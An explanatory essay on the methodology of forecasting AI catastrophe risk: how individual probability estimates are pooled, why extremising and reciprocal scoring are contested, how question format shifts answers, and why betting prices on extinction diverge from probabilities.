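The forecasting team Samotsvety had earlier put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. In 2024 it published six members' estimates of the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years: 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. A million deaths is a far lower threshold than AI catastrophe. The table shows the results of combining these estimates under three rules, and what happens if one forecaster gives a different answer.

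| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| If the 1% had been 0.01% | 17.2% | 13% | 4.8% |
| If the 40% had been 80% | 24% | 13% | 12.7% |

Samotsvety reported the 9.7%. The mean is nearly twice as high, because the two highest answers supply 75 of the 104 percentage points that go into it. The reasoning behind the 40% is among the published comments. That forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't:

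$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 40\%$$

The forecaster who answered 70% assumed that wars fought with AI would count. The group's mean therefore depends a good deal on how one person read the question.

The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, because it is sensitive to very low forecasts. Cutting the lowest forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the ordinary mean but halves the geometric mean. A single forecast of zero would make it zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from language models, returns 0 whenever any forecast is 0 and none is 1. Other researchers replace zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If Samotsvety's lowest forecaster had said zero, replacing it with one in ten thousand would give a combined forecast of 4.8%, and replacing it with one in a million would give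 2.3%.

Another member said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered about averaging the two. The arithmetic mean is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.2%. The published list contains both a 10% and a 2%, so we can't tell which method the forecaster used, if either.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analysed tournament data with thirty forecasts for each question and found that the median, which is less sensitive to outliers, generally beat the mean. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* on the forum LessWrong reported that the median and the geometric mean of odds both consistently beat the mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

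The differences are usually small. When the developers of *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts from an AI system on each question, the mean had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat the mean for AI forecasts. That paper explains why the mean is a safe choice. Whatever the outcome *o*, the following holds:

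$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their mean forecast, $\bar{p}$. The last term can't be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as their forecasts spread out.

We can't learn from most ordinary questions whether the mean or the geometric mean of odds is better for forecasting extinction, because the two rules give nearly the same answer. Forecasts of 30% and 50%, for example, combine to 40% under the mean and 39.6% under the geometric mean. But the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration began with medians of 0.1% and 25%, which combine to 12.6% under the mean and 1.8% under the geometric mean, a sevenfold difference. Taking the median of these two numbers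 doesn't help, because it equals their mean.

### Weights from past scores

Metaculus says its Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and takes no account of who has been accurate. Until November 2024 the site also ran the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts according to past performance. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. *Exploring metaculus community predictions* found a slightly larger advantage across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and noted that the difference could be significant in some categories, such as AI.

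*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, tested a blunter form of weighting that combined the forecasts of only the 5 to 30 users with the best reputations. It used 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. Metaculus updated each user's reputation score as questions resolved, based on how many points they earned relative to others. The top five users did worse than everyone else combined. The top thirty beat everyone else combined on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no top group clearly beat the whole crowd. Dropping the users with the lowest reputations made the crowd's forecasts slightly worse.

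This result is called the forecast combination puzzle. Past scores depend a lot on luck, so equal weights often do as well as weights estimated from those scores, or better. The test was also somewhat unfair to small groups, since Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open and a large crowd updates more often. One reader cited an analysis of 90 data sets by Mannes (2014), in which a select group slightly outperformed the full crowd.

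Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, is much stricter. Experts first answer test questions from their own field to which the organisers already know the answers. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the truth should fall between the low and high ones 90% of the time. The model then computes two scores. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. The information score, *I*, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to their product:

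$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \quad \text{if } C_i \geq \alpha, \text{ and otherwise } w_i = 0$$

The organisers choose the cutoff $\alpha$ that makes the combined forecast perform best on the test questions. This cutoff can leave many experts with no weight. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges missed the truth on five questions out of ten could be excluded, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only about once in 600 attempts.

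Cooke's method requires test questions that resemble the real one, and there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead recommends tracking how different kinds of forecasters do on near-term questions about AI. In an experiment it describes, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated about AI test scores by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating them. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on such questions would favour the researchers, whereas using geopolitical questions would favour the superforecasters. Neither kind of accuracy has been shown to carry over to forecasts of catastrophe.

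The formula for combining forecasts can matter as much as the weights. The earlier weighted means, which gave the XPT's superforecasters 75% and 55% of the weight, were 1.0% and 1.6%. Averaging log odds with the same weights gives 0.64% and 0.97%. Giving superforecasters 75% of the weight and taking the mean therefore produces almost the same answer as giving them 55% and averaging log odds.

### When extremising helps

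*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses an example to show why a combined forecast should sometimes be more extreme than the individual forecasts. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3, because that coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time. If two people saw the same flip, both say 2/3, and 2/3 is the right combined answer. If each saw a different flip of the same coin, both still say 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone whether to extremise.

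*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recounts Tetlock's example of the same point, in which President Obama is deciding whether to order the raid on Osama bin Laden and ten advisers each put the chance of success at 70%. If they have all read the same intelligence, the President should believe 70%, but if each has separate evidence and they started from even odds, he should be almost certain of success.

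Extremising worked well in the IARPA tournament, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log odds and then extremising as a state-of-the-art method. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* takes the ratios Tetlock estimated from the tournament, applies them to a forecast of about 20% for advanced AI, and gets 10% or 7%. Those ratios correspond to exponents of roughly 1.6 and 1.9. Applying these exponents to the AI experts' 3% forecast for extinction would give 0.4% and 0.15%, so a modest change in the exponent more than halves the estimate.

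There is a more basic problem with the direction. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) defines extremising as pushing the average away from the prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the evidence. People push away from 50% only because 50% is a convenient prior for questions about elections and wars. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the combined odds and $\ell_0$ that of the prior odds, the extremised value with exponent $\gamma$ is

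$$\ell_0 + \gamma(\ell - \ell_0)$$

Extremising a 3% forecast with $\gamma = 1.5$ lowers it to 0.54% if the prior is 50%. If the prior is 0.1%, the forecast rises to 14.7%, because the forecasters' evidence has apparently raised their estimate from a very low starting point. The participants in the 2023 collaboration couldn't agree on whether survival or extinction was the natural default, so they couldn't have agreed on whether extremising should raise or lower the forecast.

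Satopää and colleagues proved that a little extremising is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different amounts of information, but their model assumes a prior of 50%. They also expect it to be less necessary when forecasters collaborate, share resources or face a difficult problem. All three conditions held in the XPT, where teams debated for months and used the same briefing material. The size and direction of the adjustment must also come from similar questions with known outcomes, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), but nobody has a set of such questions for human extinction.

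### Shared sources

Averaging can't cancel errors that forecasters share. If everyone's errors have the same size and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, then *n* forecasters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six forecasters are worth 1.7 and the XPT's 88 superforecasters are worth 2.0. No number of extra people would take the total past two.

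Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but there are good reasons to think it is high. One of the Samotsvety forecasters started from Metaculus's 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, so anyone who averaged Samotsvety's estimate with Metaculus's would be counting some of the same opinions twice. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence everyone else, but this doesn't help when forecasters already know a famous figure. The 5% estimates in the XPT's briefing material also gave its participants a shared starting point.

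Forecasters can make the same mistake independently. Both groups in the XPT, for example, badly underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad. Any weighted average of their forecasts would have fallen between the two, so no choice of weights could have produced a good forecast.

Even on ordinary questions, the benefit of a bigger crowd is limited. A reader of *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a Metaculus question and its Brier score.

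### Choosing a rule

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the forecasts describe equally likely possibilities, only one of which is true. Multiplying the odds, which amounts to strong extremising, is right when two forecasters have independent evidence and started from even odds. The geometric mean of odds is right when both forecasters rely on the same evidence, or when both are overconfident to a particular degree.

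The disagreement over AI looks most like a choice between rival theories of how the world works. A sceptic who gives 0.1% and a worried researcher who gives 25% have mostly read the same material but interpret it through different theories. If each theory has an even chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.8%, is far too low. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case and adds that the geometric mean can be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97.5% instead of 100%.

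One reader replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket look like an excellent investment. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate that a match is very improbable, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The numbers could be the same as in the lottery, but here the tenth person's estimate is the only well-informed one. The mean is a good rule for AI risk only if the people with the highest estimates have a real chance of being right. If the worried researcher's theory has a 10% chance of being right instead of 50%, the combined estimate is 2.6%.

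A mean with openly stated weights is the best choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. Under a test used by Tammet and colleagues, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. A safeguard that costs 1.5% of the loss from extinction would therefore be worth buying at the XPT's mean of 1.69% but not at the geometric mean of 1.07%.

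The median is better for reporting what a typical forecaster thinks, as long as readers can also see the spread. The geometric mean of odds, with an exponent fitted to the same group's past questions, is a reasonable choice for elections, wars and other events that resolve often enough to check the method. For AI catastrophe, extremising would replace the forecasters' estimate with one that depends mainly on an untestable exponent and prior.

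## Can a forecast of a rare and distant event be checked?

Both groups in the XPT thought the world would probably reach 2030, 2050 and 2100 without an AI catastrophe. If it does, that will be only weak evidence in favor of the superforecasters, who were slightly more confident of that outcome. The table gives the likelihood ratio in their favor if no catastrophe happens, and the ratio in the experts' favor if one does.

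| By | Superforecasters' chance of no AI catastrophe | Experts' chance of no AI catastrophe | If none happens, favours superforecasters by | If one happens, favours experts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99.99% | 99.65% | 1.003 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 2050 | 99.27% | 95% | 1.045 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 2100 | 97.87% | 88% | 1.11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

Someone who finds the two groups equally credible today, and lives to see 2100 without an AI catastrophe, should then favour the superforecasters by only 53 to 47. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to help prevent it. For extinction, survival is the only result that people can observe, and survival to 2100 favours a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by 1.027 to 1. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, adding that participants had little reason to refine such answers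 for a tiny gain in money or credibility.

### How many questions it would take

One unlikely event can't separate the two forecasts, but many could. Suppose there were a long list of independent questions to which one forecaster always answers 3% and another always answers 0.38%. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 3/0.38, or 7.9. Each no multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 99.62/97, or 1.027. If the true chance is 3%, the average evidence per question, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is

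$$0.03 \ln\frac{3}{0.38} + 0.97 \ln\frac{97}{99.62} \approx 0.036$$

Odds of 20 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 83 questions. If the true chance is 0.38%, the log odds shift in the second forecaster's favour by an average of only 0.019 per question, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 160 questions.

Luck can still spoil a test of that length. If each of the 83 events has a 3% chance of happening, about 2.5 should happen on average. But there is a 54% chance that two or fewer will, and in that case the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster are at most about 7 to 1.

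A well-funded tournament could settle 160 questions in a few years. But questions about AI disasters would be far from independent, because most of them would involve the same systems, companies and governments. If the outcomes had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, 160 questions would estimate a frequency only about as precisely as nine or ten independent ones.

The two sides would also have to disagree about the near-term questions, and they mostly don't. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that superforecasters and experts agreed on many of the XPT's short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. If both sides expect the same things by 2030, we can't use the events of 2030 to tell which is right about 2100.

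### Testing forecasters on other rare events

Rare events of other kinds are plentiful. In any year there are hundreds of possible coups, bank failures and air crashes that each have a small chance of happening, so a tournament could test whether things that forecasters rate at 1% happen about 1% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that they happen no more often than that takes 299 of them without a single occurrence, because

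$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

At 0.38% it takes 787. At the superforecasters' one in a million for AI extinction by 2030, it takes about three million.

Tournaments have so far supplied little data for checking low-probability forecasts. IARPA left out questions about events it considered less than 10% likely. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were wrong in 16% of the cases where they claimed certainty, which is a bad sign for forecasts near 0% or 100%, though these volunteers weren't superforecasters. Many of the XPT's 38 resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, but 38 questions are a weak test. If each event had a true chance of 5%, there would still be a 14% chance that none of them occurred, and forecasters who had said 0.5% for each would look excellent. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to readers of its announcement of the results,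 described low-probability forecasting as "very little studied".

Another approach is to use rare events whose frequency is already known. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then one in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. Karger gave the answer as roughly one in 50,000. The comparison had reduced Rodriguez's error from more than twentyfold to less than twofold, but Karger warned that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average.

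Karger hopes to start with cases like this and move to harder ones. Forecasting deaths from lightning in 50 years' time is harder than forecasting them this year, because technology may change the rate, but there is still a past rate to start from. Karger admits that moving from there to an event with no past rate is hard to justify. Tests on lightning would show whether people can handle small probabilities, a skill they need to forecast extinction. They wouldn't show whether a forecaster has the right theory of how advanced AI will behave, which is mostly what superforecasters and experts disagree about.

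Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why theories matter so much when the number is tiny. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

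Superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there is one chance in a thousand that their reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone adds ten in a million, ten times the original estimate. Ord and his co-authors used safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case for this argument. Superforecasters give judgements rather than calculations, so their estimate may already allow for their own mistakes. If it does, it is mostly a claim about how rarely they are badly wrong about AI, and they have no track record that could support that claim.

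### How the question changes the number

The XPT's organisers also put their questions to 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his first thought was that the organisers could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

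The organisers then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them about ten events with known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They also had respondents fill in the blank in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
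|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower answers are hard to believe. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural hazards alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000. An estimate of one in 15 million for all causes together is about 650 times lower, even though it also includes the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.

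The higher answers may not be measurements either. Karger suspects that people who name a small percentage often can't tell 2% from one in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast for the chance that AI causes extinction and said about 15%, explaining that she had to be an optimist. Many people seem to use a percentage like a word such as "unlikely", and the smallest percentages they normally use are still large compared with the risks in question.

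The organisers changed the examples and the format together, so this survey can't show which change moved the answers. Some evidence points to the examples. When the organisers removed the lowest-probability events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest figure that remained. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may have wanted to give the lowest answer available. The format probably contributes too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting risks, reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", so a respondent who wants to express mild concern needs a smaller number in the second format. That effect seems far too weak to account for a factor of 600,000 alone. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages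 and another group common events, such as rolling a five, as odds.

The main dispute depends on whether the new format would also change superforecasters' and experts' estimates, which the institute hadn't tested as of September 2024. The employee who answered readers expected a smaller effect, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, because the public's estimates moved by nearly six orders of magnitude. If the new format cut the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by three orders of magnitude and the experts' 3% by four, the estimates would become one in 263,000 and one in 333,000, making the experts the less worried group. These effect sizes are only guesses, but nothing in the tournament rules them out.

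Expertise in AI doesn't protect people from such effects. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, some respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. The two versions are logically equivalent, yet the answers differed on every forecasting question. The survey team averaged them, which is reasonable when the answers are fairly close. But averaging 2% with one in 30 million gives about 1%, so the smaller estimate has almost no effect on the result.

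Forecasters may overestimate the probability of extinction because they count disasters that fall short of it. A reader of Morris pointed out that the XPT had questions about a 10% loss of population and a fall to 5,000 people, but nothing in between. A disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity leaves 800,000 survivors, 160 times the threshold for extinction. The reader suggested adding intermediate thresholds and breaking extinction into smaller questions, and guessed that this would produce much lower estimates.

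Forecasters might give a lower number after seeing the probability of each path to a catastrophe, but that number wouldn't necessarily be better. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every separate path to it, a finding they call the Unlikelihood Effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A few such answers would hardly change a median, but they could greatly lower a geometric mean of odds.

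### Attempts to ask better

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then they overestimate its probability. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the answer. This is a particular problem for forecasts of extinction, since nobody can get a probability from a forecaster without drawing attention to the event.

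Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the second as if it were the first and be far more careful about new technology. Another of Morris's readers replied that most of the errors are probably overestimates, because people rarely think about one-in-100-million events and so use 0.001% to mean "almost never". If so, rounding every small forecast up would overstate the risk even more.

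The institute decided to test this. Morris set out plans to check whether top forecasters can compare tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and to ask them about simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true odds. The institute also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning, a method borrowed from research on how people judge brightness and loudness. Readers suggested having forecasters choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down, or showing them what their answers imply. For instance, a forecaster who gives 1% to extinction from all diseases and 0.8% to extinction from natural ones could be shown that these answers make natural diseases 80% of the risk.

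By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was running a large experiment on ways to ask about low and moderate probabilities. Karger reported that some ways produced more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. If it does, researchers could use the better methods to question the XPT's participants again. Both groups' forecasts might change, but researchers still couldn't tell from them which group understands AI.

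### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

When no outcome will arrive in time, organisers can compare forecasters with one another instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the version that the XPT later used. It works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into teams that can't communicate.
2. Each person forecasts the answer to a question that may never resolve.
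3. The organisers take the median forecast of the other team.
4. They pay each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and that median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly should do the same, because that is the best way to get close to its median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

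Other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. All three saying zero is a stable outcome, and so is all three saying 100 million, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, and all three expect serious modelling to lead to the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable outcome.

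The last of those conditions fails for AI extinction. After four months of discussion, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts still had median estimates of 0.38% and 3%. A participant therefore can't assume that careful thinkers will all reach the same number, and has to guess which kind of careful thinker is on the other side.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

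$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected answer of the others}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others' answers is also their best guess about the truth, so they report it honestly. But a forecaster who believes 3% and expects the others to say 0.38% should answer 1.69% if they give equal weight to the truth and to a prize for matching the others, and 0.64% if the prize matters nine times as much. A bigger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves a dissenter's answer closer to the consensus.

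Private knowledge causes a related problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or 0.5%. Large teams therefore help with an obscure newspaper article, but not with the results of an unreleased AI system, which only a company's staff can see. Forecasters could also be lazy, or secretly agree on answers with a friend on the other team, so the organisers would need to keep the teams anonymous and read people's reasoning.

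### The experiments

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from an online panel to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy. Another competed on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, with no reward for accuracy. These are the median errors, in standard deviations from the control group's average, where lower is better:

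| Group | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the superforecasters' estimates, worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome, and both worked better than no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still better than no incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. However, the participants could look up last week's oil price, and the panel they were predicting turned out to be more accurate than they were. For AI extinction there is nothing similar to look up, and people dispute whether superforecasters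 are the right panel to predict.

In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both this agreement and some later research support the rankings. For example, a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people came near the bottom, and a study of European regions also found such limits among the weaker measures. But later studies mostly didn't support the forecasters' choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

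Their forecasts of the death toll were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000, which was at least within the range the forecasters considered plausible. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. People with excellent records, working carefully and with money at stake, could still share an error of nearly threefold about a disease that was already spreading. Reciprocal scoring could not detect this, because forecasters lose no money for an error that both teams share.

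Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes shifted their answers, by about 15% on average. That is a small distortion for a death toll, and it would probably be small for a forecast about AI too if participants were shifting towards a group they broadly agreed with.

The wider family of methods, called peer prediction, goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. More recent versions try to reward honesty without rewarding conformity. The psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, so a sincere minority can still score well. Waggoner and Chen proved in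 2014 that the simpler kind, which rewards people for agreeing, has a limit. As Karger and colleagues describe it, the equilibrium brings out common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know. If the best evidence about AI catastrophe is new, technical or held by a few people, this simpler kind is especially likely to miss it.

### The XPT's best predictors of other people

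The XPT avoided one of these problems by first asking participants for their own probability of each long-run disaster, without a reward. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for being close. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the published results focus on the unrewarded answers. The prize therefore didn't pull the 0.38% and 3% figures towards a consensus, but it gave participants only an indirect reason to get them right.

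The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found this for every source of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters and below the 0.24% from the five best-scoring AI experts. If the economist Matt Clancy is right to trust people who predict others well, the risk is well below the superforecaster median.

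One reason for doubt is that a person can score well by knowing what people in their own circle think, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another's forecasts. The experts came partly from a different community. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An expert who knew few superforecasters would have struggled to guess that their median was as low as 0.38%, even if the expert understood AI well.

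The scoring can favour low numbers. Suppose two participants try to guess the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% and are both wrong by a factor of eight, one guessing 0.05% and the other 3%. The squared-distance rule from the 2021 experiments penalises the high guess 64 times as heavily as the low one. Participants whose own estimates were high probably overestimated other people's too, so they would make most of the heavily penalised errors, and the top fifth would consist mostly of people with low estimates.

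The scores don't depend on what AI will actually do. If an AI system were certain to wipe out humanity in 2090, the same participants would have earned the same scores in 2022, because the answers they were trying to match would have been the same. The scores can be evidence about extinction only if people who score well also tend to be accurate on questions that have been resolved. On the XPT's first 38 such questions, people's accuracy had almost no connection with how worried they were about long-term risks. The institute plans to compare the participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the answers come in. Those results could show that people who predict their peers well also predict events decades ahead well. That would be a good reason to give more weight to the 0.088%, but the first results from beyond 2030 are still a long way off.

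## What does a betting price mean if the winners may not live to collect?

Traders in a prediction market win or lose according to what happens, whereas in the XPT, rewards for long-range forecasts depended on other participants' answers. But in a market on human extinction, the price differs from the probability because people who bet on extinction would not be alive to collect if they won, and people who bet on survival wait years for their money.

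### Why buyers and sellers don't meet

Consider a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within *T* years. Let *q* be a trader's probability for the catastrophe, *r* the annual interest they could earn elsewhere, and *c* the chance that a winner can't use the money, because they are dead or because banks and currencies have collapsed. A buyer gets a usable dollar with probability *q*(1 − *c*), and only after *T* years, so the most they should pay today is

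$$\text{highest bid} = q(1-c)e^{-rT}$$

The seller is betting on survival. To guarantee the payout, the platform makes someone who sells at price *p* put up the other 1 − *p* of the dollar. The seller collects the whole dollar if no catastrophe happens, which is worth (1 − *q*)e^(−*rT*) today. The lowest price they should accept is therefore

$$\text{lowest offer} = 1-(1-q)e^{-rT}$$

Suppose everyone agrees with the XPT's AI experts that the chance of extinction is 3%, the contract lasts four years and savings earn 4% a year. Buyers bid nothing, since *c* is 1 for extinction. Sellers ask for at least 17.3 cents. At a price of 10 cents, a seller would lock up 90 cents for a 97% chance of a dollar. The same 90 cents in savings would grow to about $1.06.

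Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived a similar gap for ordinary markets, where winners can always collect. At a price of 10 cents and with the same interest, their model implies that buyers must believe the probability is above 11.7% and sellers must believe it is below −5.6%, so even someone certain that the event won't happen has no reason to sell. They tested the model on 1,787 markets with more than 500,000 trades. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but further ahead they leaned towards 50%, which overstated the probability of unlikely events.

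Extinction makes the seller's position stranger than the formula suggests, because savings are useless after extinction too. Someone who would otherwise have saved the money until the deadline only needs to compare the futures in which people survive. In those futures the contract returns $1 and the savings return (1 − *p*)e^(*rT*), so the lowest acceptable price is

$$1 - e^{-rT} \approx 14.8 \text{ cents}$$

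A saver who thinks extinction is impossible and one who thinks it is 50% likely would both sell the contract at 15 cents and refuse to sell at 14. If savers like these set the price, it reflects interest rates rather than the probability of extinction.

A buyer could still hope to sell the contract at a profit before a catastrophe. The blog Strange Loop Canon argues that pessimists who expect others to become alarmed can bet on that, but those who expect everyone to die without warning have nothing to bet on. Even the first group needs to find later buyers for a contract that will never pay those buyers anything they can use. A rising price could mean that traders expect more publicity about extinction, regardless of how likely they think extinction is.

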